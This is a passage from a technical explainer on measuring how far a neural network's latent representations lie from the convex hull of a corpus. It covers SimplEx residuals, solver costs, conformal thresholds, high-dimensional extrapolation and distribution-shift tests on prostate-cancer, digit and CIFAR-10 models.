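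Philip Wolfe's 1974 minimum-norm-point method finds the exact answer in finitely many steps. It first shifts the coordinates so that the new input is at the origin, and keeps a small active set of examples. For P it could start with B, the nearest patient. Moving towards C would reduce the distance, so it adds C and finds the closest point on the whole line through B and C. That point has positive weights, 0.64 and 0.36, and A's dot product there is −5.76, so the method stops. If a weight had been negative, the method would have moved towards that point only until the first weight reached zero, dropped that example and repeated the step with the rest. The active set never has more than d + 1 examples.

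In bad cases the number of steps can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. *The Minimum Euclidean-Norm Point on a Convex Polytope* (2017) gave the first such case, for a version that always adds the nearest useful example. Disser and Mosis (2026), in *Wolfe's Minimum-Norm-Point Method Generalizes the Simplex Method*, proved the same for Wolfe's original rule, which adds the example with the largest dot product. Their result extends to the Lawson–Hanson algorithm, which the standard non-negative least-squares routines in MATLAB and SciPy use. These results are compatible with Lacoste-Julien and Jaggi's proof of geometric convergence, which also covers Wolfe's method, because the rate depends on the shape of the hull and can be extremely slow. A program can handle such cases by limiting the number of steps and reporting the bracket.

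A general quadratic-programming solver can also find the weights to high precision. The usual formulation needs the inner product of every pair of examples. For 1,000 examples that is a million numbers, but for 50,000 it is 2.5 billion, or about 20 gigabytes. The table compares the approximate number of multiplications each method needs, where s is the size of Wolfe's active set.

| Solver | Work | For n = 1,000 and d = 50 |
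|---|---|---|
| SimplEx | 2nd per step | 100,000 per step |
| Frank–Wolfe | nd per step | 50,000 per step |
| Wolfe's method | nd + s³ + ds² per step | at most about 310,000 per step |
| Dense quadratic program | n²d once per corpus, then about n³ per step | 50 million, then about a billion per step |

The s³ + ds² term, from *Provable Submodular Minimization using Wolfe's Algorithm* (2014), is the computation needed to find the closest point in the active set's affine hull. Another option, projected gradient descent, takes a gradient step on the weights and then moves them to the nearest valid set of weights. *First-order methods for the convex hull membership problem* (2021) puts the second step at about n log n operations.

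SimplEx is slow largely because of its small, fixed learning rate, and other methods that keep all weights positive can be fast. Chok and Vasil (2023), in *Optimization Over a Probability Simplex*, derive one by writing each weight as a square divided by the sum of all the squares. In the method's continuous form, the objective after time T exceeds its minimum by at most log(n)/T, where n is the number of examples, so going from 1,000 examples to 50,000 raises this bound by little more than half. They tested a discrete version, which chooses the best length for each step, on hulls of 1,000 to 5,000 points in 10 to 50 dimensions. Pairwise Frank–Wolfe was faster in 10 dimensions, but their method was faster on average in all the higher dimensions tested. They set any weight below 10⁻¹⁰ to exactly zero.

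*A Sketching Method for Finding the Closest Point on a Convex Hull* (Yousefzadeh, 2021) presents an algorithm for very large corpora that takes advantage of most weights ending up at zero. With 60,000 examples, Yousefzadeh expects only 30 to 100 non-zero weights. The algorithm sorts the examples by their distance from the input, divides them into pieces and solves the problem for the closest piece. It then adds the next piece with zero weights, continues from the previous solution, and repeats this until it has included the whole corpus. Each round alternates a fast gradient step over all the weights with a slower one over the non-zero weights. The final answer is exact because the last round covers every example and ends only when the conditions for an optimum hold. Yousefzadeh describes the algorithm as faster than off-the-shelf solvers but reports no timings.

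Yousefzadeh's *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) applied this scheme to CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, with 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each. The nearest point in the hull to one test image was a blend of 26 training images. An approximate solver was faster and generally estimated the distance well, but Yousefzadeh rejected it because its blended images were not clear enough. Their clarity doesn't matter when only the distance is needed, as a warning score.

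### Choosing the corpus

Adding an example to the corpus never shrinks the hull, so it never raises the residual. P's residual is 5 if the corpus contains only A, 3 with A and B, and 2.4 with all three patients. A fourth patient at (3, 2) would reduce it to 1.41. A residual can therefore only be interpreted relative to its corpus, and a threshold chosen for 100 examples will be too high for 1,000. Crabbé and colleagues used corpora of the same size when they compared explanations for an American and a British doctor.

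A single bad record can make an unfamiliar patient look familiar. If a data-entry error puts a corpus patient at (8, 6), P is halfway between that record and A, and his residual falls to zero. A small random corpus can cause the opposite error, because it may contain no example of a rare but ordinary type of patient, who will then look unfamiliar even if the network trained on hundreds like him. Crabbé and colleagues leave open how best to select a corpus. One reasonable compromise would be to compute the warning score from a large, cleaned sample of the training set and the explanation from a smaller corpus that the doctor knows.

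Many examples may be redundant. An extreme point is an example that no blend of the others can reproduce, and removing every example that is not an extreme point leaves the hull and all residuals unchanged. *Robust Vertex Enumeration for Convex Hulls in High Dimensions* (Awasthi, Kalantari and Zhang, 2018) gives an algorithm that finds the K extreme points of n examples in about nK(d + 1/γ²) operations, where γ is the smallest distance from any extreme point to the hull of the others, divided by the diameter of the corpus. The search becomes slow if some extreme points lie very close to the hull of the others. An approximate version drops those points too and guarantees that no residual rises by more than a chosen fraction of the diameter. In the triangle, whose diameter is 5, a fraction of 0.05 would allow an increase of up to 0.25.

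Removing training examples that are blends of others probably saves little when representations have many dimensions. In the last hidden layer of a network trained on CIFAR-10, which has 64 numbers per image, Yousefzadeh found every test image outside the hull of the training images. If new images are almost never blends of the training images, few training images are likely to be blends of each other, so nearly all are extreme points. Removing the blends can also make explanations worse, because a new patient's closest match may be among the examples removed.

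One can also choose a separate corpus for each input. *Dual feature-based and example-based explanation methods* takes the K nearest neighbours of the input and keeps the extreme points of their hull. The distance to this local hull is never less than the distance to the full one. For example, a patient at (1.3, 1.0) is inside the triangle, so the distance to the full hull is zero. The two nearest corpus patients are A and C, and the distance to the segment between them is 1.3. The local score depends on K and needs its own threshold.

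### Setting the threshold

Since the residual has no natural scale, its threshold has to come from ordinary inputs. The simplest method is to compute the residual for a calibration sample, a set of ordinary inputs that played no part in training the network or forming the corpus. A conformal p-value then ranks each new input among them. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, treat low scores as suspicious. For the residual, where high scores are suspicious, the formula becomes

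p = (1 + the number of calibration residuals at least as large as the new one) / (m + 1),

where m is the size of the calibration sample. Suppose that nine held-out patients have residuals of 0, 0, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.2 and 1.6.

| Residual of the new patient | Calibration residuals at least as large | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 1.0 | 2 | 0.3 |
| 0 | 9 | 1.0 |

If the new patient comes from the same population as the nine, his residual is equally likely to have any of the ten ranks. It has at most a 10% chance of being the largest, so flagging patients with p ≤ 0.1 gives a false-alarm rate of at most 10%. With nine calibration patients, the p-value is never below 0.1, so a lower threshold would flag no one. A 5% rate requires at least 19 calibration patients, and a 1% rate at least 99.

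This argument works for any fixed way of scoring patients. Even an unfinished SimplEx search gives valid p-values if it runs for the same number of steps on calibration patients and new ones. The p-values do not show how many unfamiliar patients the threshold will flag, and with a poor score, the threshold will miss most of them at any false-alarm rate.

Corpus members cannot serve as calibration patients. Each can be reproduced exactly by putting all the weight on himself, so his residual is zero. With nine of them as the calibration sample, any new patient outside the hull would get a p-value of 0.1 and a warning, however close he was. Removing each member in turn and measuring his distance from the hull of the rest makes the calibration residuals too large, because that hull is smaller than the one used for new patients. In the triangle these distances are 2.4, 4 and 3, so P's residual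 of 2.4 would look ordinary. Training patients outside the corpus are also unsuitable, because the network has adapted to them and may represent them differently from new patients.

Bates and colleagues stress that the guarantee is an average over possible calibration samples, but a hospital has only one. With 99 calibration patients and a nominal rate of 5%, the hospital's actual false-alarm rate has a 95% chance of being between about 1.7% and 10%. With 999 patients, the range narrows to about 3.7% to 6.4%. Bates and colleagues also construct adjusted p-values that are valid for at least a chosen share of calibration samples, although tests using them sometimes detect fewer outliers.

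If a hospital tests 1,000 patients and 10 are unfamiliar, a 5% false-alarm rate produces about 50 false alarms and at most 10 true ones. To limit the expected share of its warnings that are false, the hospital can use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which adjusts the cut-off to the whole list of p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that this limit still holds on average when all the p-values share one calibration sample. Sharing a sample does make Fisher's method, which combines p-values to test whether a group contains any outliers, unreliable. In large samples with three new patients for every calibration patient, its nominal 5% error rate rises to 20.5%.

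Including unfamiliar patients in the calibration sample usually makes the detector flag too few patients. If two unfamiliar patients with residuals of 3 replaced the patient with a residual of 1.6, the sample would have ten patients and P's p-value would rise from 0.1 to 3/11, or about 0.27. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) reports the same effect in real data, where contamination pushed the false-alarm rate well below its target and reduced the power to detect outliers.

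The calibration sample also determines what counts as ordinary. If the British hospital calibrates on held-out American patients, a warning means that a man is unusual compared with the population the training data came from. If it calibrates on its own patients, a 5% threshold will flag only about 5% of them, even if the network is extrapolating for all of them.

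## How far ordinary test inputs lie from the hull

With 50 numbers per patient, almost every new patient may lie outside the corpus hull, even those very similar to patients in the corpus. Being outside the hull would then be useless as a warning. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) make this objection about neural networks in general in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*. They call a prediction interpolation if the input is in the hull of the training set, and extrapolation otherwise. They argue that interpolation almost never happens above about 100 dimensions. Networks are often accurate anyway, so in their view hull membership does not indicate how well a network will do on new data.

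### How many examples it takes to enclose a new point

Balestriero and colleagues start from a 1988 theorem by Imre Bárány and Zoltán Füredi about points spread evenly through a ball. As Balestriero and colleagues state it, when the number of dimensions d is large, the convex hull of N points almost certainly contains a new point if N is above 2^(d/2)/d, and almost certainly does not if N is below it. This threshold is about 671,000 points for d = 50 and about 67 million for d = 64. The SimplEx corpora of 100 patients and 1,000 digits and the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 are all far below both numbers.

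Even these thresholds are far too low for the hull to enclose a typical new point. A point lies outside the hull if a hyperplane can separate it from every example. For a point at distance r from the centre of a ball of radius 1, the cap beyond the point holds roughly (1 − r²)^(d/2) of the ball's volume, so enclosing the point takes at least about (1 − r²)^(−d/2) examples. At r = 0.71 this is 2^(d/2) examples, and only about one point in 2^(d/2) is that close to the centre. A sample of roughly this size will therefore contain about one point that the others enclose. The formula gives the sample size at which examples begin to enclose each other, which is much smaller than the size needed to enclose most new points.

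In 50 dimensions, half of a ball's volume lies in the outermost 1.4% of its radius, where points are much harder to enclose. *Random Volumes in d-dimensional Polytopes* (2020) puts the number of examples needed to fill most of the ball at roughly d^(d/2), or about 3 × 10⁴² for d = 50. *Threshold phenomena for high-dimensional random polytopes* (2018) likewise finds that the number has to grow faster than exponentially with dimension. If latent representations filled their space evenly, no training set could enclose a noticeable share of new inputs. A small training set might not even enclose the centre. By a theorem J. G. Wendel proved in 1962, 100 random points drawn from a symmetric distribution in 50 dimensions have only an even chance of enclosing its centre.

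Real data may not fill its space, so Balestriero and colleagues tried three kinds of artificial data, estimating each probability from 500,000 trials. When the data varied in all d dimensions, the number of examples needed to keep a constant chance that their hull contained a new point grew exponentially with d. When the data lay in a flat four-dimensional subspace, increasing d did not change the number needed. When the data lay along a single curve that bent through all d dimensions, the number needed again grew exponentially, even though one coordinate was enough to locate a point on the curve.

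Whether a new input falls inside the convex hull therefore depends on the dimension of the data's affine hull, the smallest flat space containing the data. If a network's representations of patients vary with only a few underlying quantities but lie on a curved surface that spans all 50 dimensions, most new patients will still fall outside the convex hull.

### Image features and patient records

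Balestriero and colleagues also tested ResNet-18, an image network whose last hidden layer has 512 numbers. They picked 10, 20 or 30 of these numbers at random and counted the test images inside the hull of the training images. They did this for a version of the network trained on ImageNet photographs and for one that still had its random starting weights.

| Images | Network | Inside with 10 numbers | With 20 | With 30 |
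|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Trained | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| Handwritten digits | Random | 94% | 21% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Trained | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Random | 88% | 23% | 0% |
| ImageNet | Trained | 90% | 26% | 1% |
| ImageNet | Random | 91% | 30% | 3% |

A blend that reproduces all 512 numbers also reproduces any 30 of them, so the share of images inside the full hull can be no higher than the share in the last column. For ImageNet, that is at most about 1%, even with a million training images. With 20 or 30 numbers, training the network brought more images inside the hull only for the digits, and those results varied widely depending on which numbers were selected.

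Patient records have fewer dimensions, and more of them fall inside the hull. In *To what extent should we trust AI models when they extrapolate?*, Yousefzadeh and Cao (2022) tested whether raw records lay inside the hull, without using a network. About 15% of test records lay outside in a study of HIV patients, which had 23 features and 838,860 training records. The share was 54% for a credit-risk dataset from the company FICO, which also has 23 features, and 52% for census records that researchers use to predict income, with 32,561 training examples.

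Categories explain part of the high figure for the census. A blend can match a yes-or-no entry exactly only if every example in it has the same entry. A woman from Thailand with a managerial job is therefore inside the hull only if training examples that match her in every category surround her in age, education and working hours. For 7% of the test records, the training set contained nobody with the same sex, race, country of origin, marital status and type of work.

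ReLU units create the same difficulty in the last hidden layers of the prostate-cancer and digit networks. Their output can't go below zero, so if a unit is at zero for a new patient, an exact blend can't include any corpus patient for whom that unit is above zero, even at 0.01.

### What distance adds

Those two corpus patients do affect the residual differently. Using the first one in the blend leaves an error of at most 0.01 in that unit, which adds almost nothing to the residual. *Improved uncertainty quantification for neural networks with Bayesian last layer* (2023) notes more generally that a point is either in the hull or not, but a network may still give a trustworthy prediction for a point just outside it.

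Ordinary inputs can nearly all lie outside the hull and still have small residuals. Suppose that 1,000 corpus representations vary with a standard deviation of 1 in four directions and only 0.01 in the other 46. Stretching the 46 narrow directions a hundredfold would make this cloud round without moving any point into or out of the hull, since invertible linear maps preserve membership. New points from the original flat cloud are therefore outside as often as they would be in a round 50-dimensional one, which is nearly always. But some blend will usually match a new point's four main coordinates, leaving a mismatch of less than about 0.1 in the other 46. An unfamiliar input that departs from the corpus by 1 in one of the narrow directions would also be outside, but its residual would be close to 1, about ten times as large.

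Yousefzadeh's 2021 study of CIFAR-10 found a similar contrast using the raw pixels of real images. All the test images were outside the hull of the training images. After Yousefzadeh shuffled the pixel values of both sets, which destroys every picture, the test images were all still outside but much further away. Yousefzadeh puts the increase at orders of magnitude, but it can't be that large for every image, because some unshuffled images are already about 3,500 from the hull and no two points in the pixel space are more than about 14,100 apart. The argument depends only on the direction of the change. Ordinary images lie closer to the hull than shuffled ones because the training set contains pictures with related content.

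Yousefzadeh and Mollick (2021), in *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models*, report that the distance from CIFAR-10 test images to the hull ranges from 1% to 27% of the hull's diameter. When they measured distance in raw pixels, the furthest images were mostly white or black pictures, whose values are at the extremes of the scale. When they used the last hidden layer of a trained network instead, the furthest images seemed to have no close counterpart in the training set. Distance in the hidden layer appears to follow content more closely, although they judged this by eye from a few examples.

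They also describe an experiment by Webb and colleagues in which networks became worse at visual analogy problems as distance from the training hull grew. This is more direct support for using distance, but the images were simple shapes that varied in brightness, size and position.

Distance from the hull also depends on the scale of each feature. Yousefzadeh and Cao measured it in each feature's raw units and picked out one HIV patient whose distance, 189, was typical of the patients outside the hull. His platelet count was 256, against 133 at the nearest point in the hull, and this difference accounts for about 42% of the squared distance. His creatinine, a marker of kidney function, was 10.9 against 1.1, which suggests severe kidney disease, yet this difference contributes less than 1%. Differences that would not concern a doctor can therefore add far more to the distance than ones that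 would.

### CIFAR-10 in a layer of 64 numbers

How much an ordinary residual matters depends on what else is nearby in the latent space. *Decision Boundaries and Convex Hulls in the Feature Space* (Yousefzadeh, 2022) compares the distance to the hull with the distance to the nearest decision boundary, where the predicted class changes, for a network that sorts CIFAR-10 photographs into ten classes with over 90% accuracy. All the test images lie outside the hull in the network's last hidden layer, so a warning threshold of zero would flag every one of them.

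The first test image, a cat, lies 0.508 from the hull and 2.546 from the nearest decision boundary, beyond which the network would classify it as a bird. Moving its representation to the nearest point in the hull therefore cannot change the network's answer. There are 437 training images within 2.546 of it, so the image is in a well-populated part of the latent space even though it is outside the hull.

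For 78.3% of the test images, the hull is closer than the nearest decision boundary, so moving the image's representation to the hull cannot change the model's answer. It could change the answer for the other 21.7%, many of which Yousefzadeh considers ambiguous. But when Yousefzadeh replaced every test image's representation with the nearest point in the hull, accuracy did not change. Some corrected answers could have offset new errors, but probably only a few, since a large number of changes would be unlikely to cancel exactly.

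Doing the same with raw pixels reduced accuracy to 33%. A blend of photographs is a blurred overlay, which the network often classified differently from the original.

| | Last hidden layer | Raw pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Test images outside the hull | all | all |
| Accuracy after moving each image to its nearest blend | unchanged, above 90% | 33% |
| Supporting images with the same class as the test image | 78% | 27% |

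The last row gives the number of training images with positive weight in the nearest blend. With ten equally common classes, an average of 10% of randomly chosen images would share the test image's class. For the cat, the four training images with the largest weights are all cats in the latent space, but a cat, a car, a deer and a dog in pixel space.

Some of this agreement follows from training, which pushed images of the same class together in the last hidden layer. An image that the network classifies correctly will therefore usually be near others of its class. The result still matters for a doctor reading an explanation, because it means the corpus weights for an ordinary input mostly point to relevant cases. It also suggests that the residual for an ordinary input, though never zero, lies mostly in directions that do not affect the answer.

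### How well SimplEx reconstructs ordinary inputs

Crabbé and colleagues tested reconstruction with their much smaller corpora of 100 patients and 1,000 digits. They trained a network, drew a random corpus from its training set, and approximated the representations of held-out test inputs with blends of at most K corpus examples. They repeated each experiment ten times, training a new network and drawing a new corpus each time.

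Their measure is

R² = 1 − (sum of squared distances from each input to its blend) / (sum of squared distances from each input to the average input).

R² is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 when the average is used for every input. Because R² uses squared distances, errors look smaller than they are. At an R² of 0.99, the typical distance to the blend is still 10% of the typical distance to the average, and at 0.9 it is 32%.

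Crabbé and colleagues report R² values close to 1 on both tasks, for the latent representations and for the output scores. The blends stopped improving at about K = 5 examples, although the point in the hull nearest to an input outside it can need up to 50 in this layer. Five examples span only four dimensions, which suggests that the representations around a typical input vary mainly in a few directions.

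SimplEx was more accurate, and varied less between runs, than either of two averages of the K nearest corpus examples, especially with the small prostate-cancer corpus. One average weighted the examples equally, and the other gave closer examples more weight. Both improved at first and then worsened as K grew, because they had to include increasingly irrelevant examples, whereas SimplEx could give such examples almost no weight.

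In the latent space, SimplEx would have been closer to the input than an average of neighbours on almost any data, because such an average is itself a blend and can never be closer than the nearest point of the hull. The experiment is more informative about the size of the advantage and about the output scores, where SimplEx is not guaranteed to do better.

The comparison with the representer theorem is weak evidence. Under this theorem, a network's score is a sum of contributions from its training examples, each depending on the network's error on the example and the example's similarity to the new input. Crabbé and colleagues obtained an R² of about −66 million for prostate cancer and −7.2 for digits. They point out that the theorem requires the whole training set and a network trained to full convergence, and that they met neither condition.

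The gap between the two values probably comes from the scale of the formula, which divides by the strength of the weight decay. That strength was 0.00001 for the prostate-cancer network and 0.1 for the digit network. This difference alone makes the prostate-cancer contributions 10,000 times larger and the squared errors 100 million times larger.

Crabbé and colleagues also tried using influence scores as weights on the digit task. For each test image, they kept the K corpus images with the most helpful influence on the prediction and weighted them in proportion to their scores. The resulting blends were poor approximations, which is unsurprising because an example's influence need not reflect its position in the latent space.

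The strong weight decay may have made the digits easier to reconstruct, because a network under such a penalty is likely to learn simpler representations. The penalty lowered the network's accuracy from more than 99% to between 94% and 96%. Crabbé and colleagues turned weight decay off when they later used the residual to detect handwritten letters, so the R² for that network could be lower.

Another test used artificial time series, in which each value was 0.7 times the previous one plus 0.25 times the one before that, plus some noise. SimplEx again reconstructed the representations more accurately than the neighbour averages did. The network's last hidden layer had 100 numbers, but the best possible forecast depends only on the two latest values, so the representations were probably easy to reconstruct.

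### Why close blends are possible

R² cannot be close to 1 if the representations fill their space evenly. If the 50 numbers varied independently, each with a standard deviation of 1, a new patient would typically be about 7.1 from the average. Along the direction from the average to the new patient, he would be at 7.1, and the furthest of 100 corpus patients would be at about 2.5. The residual would be at least the difference, 4.6, so R² could be at most about 0.58. With a corpus of 1,000, the furthest patient would be at about 3.2, and R² could still be at most about 0.71.

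The prostate-cancer and digit networks did much better than this, so their representations must vary mostly in a few directions, form tight groups, or both. This is compatible with Balestriero and colleagues' results, since small variations in the remaining directions are enough to put nearly every new input outside the hull. SimplEx can reconstruct such inputs well, though not exactly.

*Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot, 2022) provides evidence that a few directions are enough for accurate predictions. In networks for digits and CIFAR-10, an autoencoder compressed the 128 numbers in the last hidden layer to between 2 and 16, then rebuilt the 128 for the network to use in its prediction. Four or eight numbers preserved the accuracy, and more accurate networks needed fewer. With four or eight numbers, nearly all test inputs fell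 inside the hull of the training set, compared with about half with 16.

Bonnasse-Gahot concludes that networks do interpolate if we look at the underlying quantities. This can be true even when the inputs lie outside the hull in the layer itself. Suppose that two units respond to a single underlying quantity and that, as it changes, their values trace a quarter of a circle of radius 1. If the training set has one point at each end of the arc, the hull is the straight line between them. A new point halfway along the arc lies between the two training points in terms of the underlying quantity, but it is 0.29 outside the hull. With ten training points spaced evenly along the arc, a point midway between two neighbours is only 0.004 outside. Adding training points makes this distance very small but never brings the new points inside the hull.

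Compression can also make points appear inside a hull when they were outside it in the original space. Balestriero and colleagues used eight common methods to reduce the corners of a high-dimensional cube to two dimensions. No corner of the cube lies in the hull of the others, but in the resulting pictures many of them are surrounded by other corners. Some of the test inputs in Bonnasse-Gahot's compressed spaces may be inside for the same reason. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) says both accounts are probably right, with most predictions close to interpolation on the underlying surface and outside the convex hull.

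Only the uncompressed layer matters for the residual, because SimplEx does not compress the layer. Compression can preserve accuracy while discarding some of the layer's variation, and an unfamiliar input may stand out in that variation.

Bonnasse-Gahot also tested whether hull membership or distance better predicts errors, using the 16-dimensional compressed space, where inputs fall on both sides of the hull. Distance to the nearest training example predicted whether the network would classify an input correctly, and membership added little reliable information. An input inside the hull but far from any example was more likely to be misclassified, while one just outside but close to an example was usually classified correctly. The main exception was a simple network that performed poorly on CIFAR-10, for which some of the distance measures did not follow the pattern. These results favour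 distance over membership, but they concern distance to a single example, so they don't show whether distance to the hull would predict errors as well.

### Transformers and language models

Comparable measurements on transformers, the design behind today's language models, are hard to find. Recent papers on language models tend to use the hull as a concept. *How Large Language Models (LLMs) Extrapolate* (2025) uses it to explain what it means for a model to go beyond its training data. *The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026) predicts that language models will fail catastrophically at tasks that require combinations of parameters outside the hull of the training examples. That hull is built from descriptions of tasks, such as the settings of an experiment, not from latent representations. The same prediction would clearly be wrong for the latent space of the CIFAR-10 network, which classifies more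 than 90% of the test images correctly although all of them lie outside the training hull.

The hidden layers of large language models have thousands of dimensions, so new text will almost certainly lie outside the hull of any practical corpus. It is an open question whether it lies as close to the hull as the digits and patients did. The good reconstructions came from layers of 50 or 100 dimensions in small networks, each trained on one narrow task. A language model represents far more varied inputs, and five examples may not be enough to reconstruct one.

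## Experiments that use the residual to find shifted data

The reconstruction experiments used only ordinary inputs. To test whether unfamiliar inputs have larger residuals, Crabbé and colleagues mixed equal numbers of ordinary and shifted inputs, sorted them from largest residual to smallest, and checked whether the shifted inputs came first. They did this with three networks.

| Network's task | Ordinary inputs | Shifted inputs | Neighbours in the rival scores | Runs | Residual against its rivals |
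|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate-cancer mortality | 100 American patients | 100 British patients | 7 | 10 | better |
| Handwritten digits | 100 digits | 100 letters | 5 | 10 | about equal |
| Time-series forecasting | 1,000 ordinary series | 1,000 oscillating series | 3 | 5 | better |

The two rival scores are the distances from the input to the two neighbour averages used in the reconstruction experiments.

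### Counting shifted inputs down the list

The measure uₙ is the number of shifted inputs among the first n in the sorted list. With 100 shifted and 100 unshifted inputs, uₙ equals n for a perfect ranking until all 100 shifted inputs are found, and is about n/2 for a random order.

Crabbé and colleagues published these counts as curves, averaged over the runs, and gave no AUROC values. Anyone with the counts could calculate them. Adding up uₙ over the whole list counts every pair in which a shifted input ranks above an ordinary one, plus a fixed amount because each shifted input also counts itself and the shifted inputs above it. With P shifted and N ordinary inputs,

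AUROC = (u₁ + u₂ + … + u_(P+N) − P(P + 1)/2) / (P · N).

For example, if the order is shifted, shifted, ordinary, shifted, ordinary, ordinary, the counts are 1, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 3, which add up to 14. Subtracting 6 and dividing by 9 gives 0.89, because the ranking has eight of the nine pairs in the right order.

The counts also give the false-alarm rate, since n − uₙ of the first n inputs are ordinary. With 100 ordinary patients, the rate reaches 5% when the inspector has met five of them, so detection at low false-alarm rates depends on a handful of patients in each run. Even the AUROC is imprecise at this sample size. If its true value were 0.7, its standard error in a single run with 100 patients from each country would be about 0.04, though averaging ten runs reduces this.

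### American and British patients

For the transatlantic test, Crabbé and colleagues trained the mortality network on American patients and drew the corpus from the same population. The British patients were generally older and at earlier clinical stages. The residual identified them more reliably than either neighbour average did, but no score came close to a perfect ranking. Crabbé and colleagues attribute the imperfect rankings to Americans who resemble British patients. The summary statistics support this explanation, since the listed ranges overlap for both age (60 to 73 for the Americans and 64 to 76 for the British) and antigen (5 to 11 and 8 to 21). This overlap may make a perfect ranking impossible for any score.

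In the American registry, 93.8% of patients survived or died of something other than prostate cancer, so for this test Crabbé and colleagues selected a subset in which half had died of it. They balanced the British patients in the same way. Both groups therefore had a far higher proportion of fatal cancers than a hospital would see, and a hospital's ordinary patients could have quite different residuals.

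Record-keeping may also explain some of the difference between the countries. The network's inputs include a tumour's grade and its two Gleason scores, which describe how abnormal the tissue looks under a microscope. A fixed rule normally determines the grade from the Gleason scores, but Crabbé and colleagues found patients in their datasets whose records break it. Some records followed a different convention, and others had missing entries that someone had filled in without applying the rule. Crabbé and colleagues warn that their models are only illustrations and should not be used in medicine.

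If these irregularities are more common in one country's records, the residual may partly detect how hospitals recorded the patients, and the test would be weaker evidence that it picks up medical differences between them. The file names in Crabbé's code repository, *SimplEx*, suggest that the two countries' records differ in this way, since the American file has "imputed" in its name and the British one doesn't. A warning would still be reasonable, because a network can also make mistakes on records that follow an unfamiliar convention.

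Outsiders can rerun the digit and time-series tests with Crabbé's code, but they can't rerun the prostate-cancer test because its datasets are private. It is the only one of the three tests that uses data from real patients.

### Letters and oscillating series

In the digit test, the corpus was 1,000 training images and the shifted inputs were handwritten letters. Crabbé and colleagues conclude that the network's latent representations distinguish letters from digits, but all three scores detected the letters about equally well. This may be because a corpus of 1,000 images usually contains several close matches for an ordinary digit, so a simple average of neighbours is a good reconstruction. Some letters are also impossible to detect reliably, because a handwritten O can be identical to a zero.

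The time-series test used a much larger shift. The ordinary series follow the same noisy rule as in the reconstruction test, in which the previous value has a coefficient of 0.7. In the shifted series, that coefficient is −0.7. Without the noise, two series that both start with 1 and 1 would continue like this:

| Series | Next four values |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.95, 0.92, 0.88, 0.84 |
| Shifted | −0.45, 0.57, −0.51, 0.50 |

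Once the effect of the starting values has faded, the correlation between neighbouring values is about 0.93 in the ordinary series and −0.93 in the shifted ones, a difference anyone could see on a plot. The residual gave the best ranking here too, but because the change is so obvious, this is weak evidence that the residual can detect subtle ones.

### What the designs leave open

The tests show that the residual can rank inputs from another source above ordinary ones, sometimes better than a neighbour average does, but not that it finds the inputs on which the network is wrong. A British hospital that adopts the American model has almost only British patients, so it gains little from a score that separates British patients from American ones. Its doctors need to know which patients the model's predictions will be wrong for. Crabbé and colleagues do not report whether predictions were worse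 for British patients with large residuals than for those with small ones.

Using a test set in which half the inputs are shifted also makes detection look more useful than it would be where shifted inputs are rare. If a threshold flags 60% of shifted inputs and 10% of ordinary ones, 86% of its warnings are correct when half the inputs are shifted, but only about 6% are correct when one input in 100 is shifted, even though the AUROC is the same.

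The choice of baselines is a bigger weakness. Both average neighbours, and the number of neighbours was chosen for the best reconstruction instead of the best detection. Crabbé and colleagues did not test the distance to the single nearest example, a Gaussian score such as the Mahalanobis distance to the training data, or the network's own confidence. Confidence would have been an especially useful comparison for the letters, since Hein and colleagues' digit network reached an AUROC of 0.88 on letters with confidence alone. They also did not compare against the raw records, although ranking the patients by antigen level would probably have found some of the British ones without any network.

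The networks in the SimplEx tests were also small, and each faced only one kind of shift. Claros Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) ran a larger comparison in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*. They tested detectors on four image datasets, using both convolutional networks trained from scratch and a fine-tuned transformer, and ranked the detectors with a statistical test that corrects for the number of comparisons. The SimplEx tests have no such correction, and three shifts are too few to show how the residual would rank against the usual detectors.

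### Acting on a flag

Crabbé and colleagues advise scepticism when the residual is large but do not say what a doctor should do next. A sensible first step would be to check the record, since a mistyped antigen level can make an ordinary patient look unfamiliar. If the record is correct, the doctor can give the prediction less weight and rely more on her own assessment. She should also be careful with the explanation, because even the closest matches in the corpus may not be very similar to her patient.

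The corpus patients can provide a second warning if the doctor knows their outcomes and what the model predicted for them. Crabbé and colleagues explained the model's prediction for a misclassified British patient twice, once with 1,000 American patients and once with 1,000 British ones. Both explanations consisted mostly of patients whom the model had also misclassified, so either would have given a doctor reason to doubt the prediction. This warning works even when the residual is small, but it depends on the corpus. For another misclassified British patient, only the British explanation gave cause for doubt.

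The two warnings can call for different corpora. The doctor needs a corpus that represents the network's training data, here American patients, to find out whether the network is extrapolating. She needs local patients with known outcomes to check whether it makes mistakes on patients like hers. If she uses only a British corpus, a British patient may have a small residual even though the network never trained on anyone like him.

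In a later paper, *What is Flagged in Uncertainty Quantification?* (2022), Sun, van Breugel and colleagues, including Crabbé and van der Schaar, sort inputs with doubtful predictions into those unlike the training data, those near a boundary between classes, and those that resemble examples the model got wrong. The last two groups can overlap. For the first group, they suggest collecting labelled data from the unfamiliar region. Fine-tuning the model may help with inputs near a boundary, and a different classifier might do better on inputs that resemble misclassified examples.

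The residual addresses only the first of these reasons. A patient halfway between two well-represented groups may be easy to reconstruct but hard to classify. Even for unfamiliar inputs, Sun and colleagues use density instead of the residual. They estimate how densely the training examples surround the input in the latent space, and flag the input if this density is lower than for every training example. This method can also flag inputs in an empty region inside the hull, which the residual cannot.

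### Tracing the match back to features

SimplEx also shows which features of a corpus patient connect him to the new one. It starts from a baseline patient, whose features all have their average values in the training set, and changes him gradually into the corpus patient along a straight line. At each step, it calculates how much the change in each feature moves the latent representation. Adding up the steps for feature i gives a vector that Crabbé and colleagues call the integrated Jacobian:

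jᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ⁰) · ∫₀¹ (∂g/∂xᵢ) dt,

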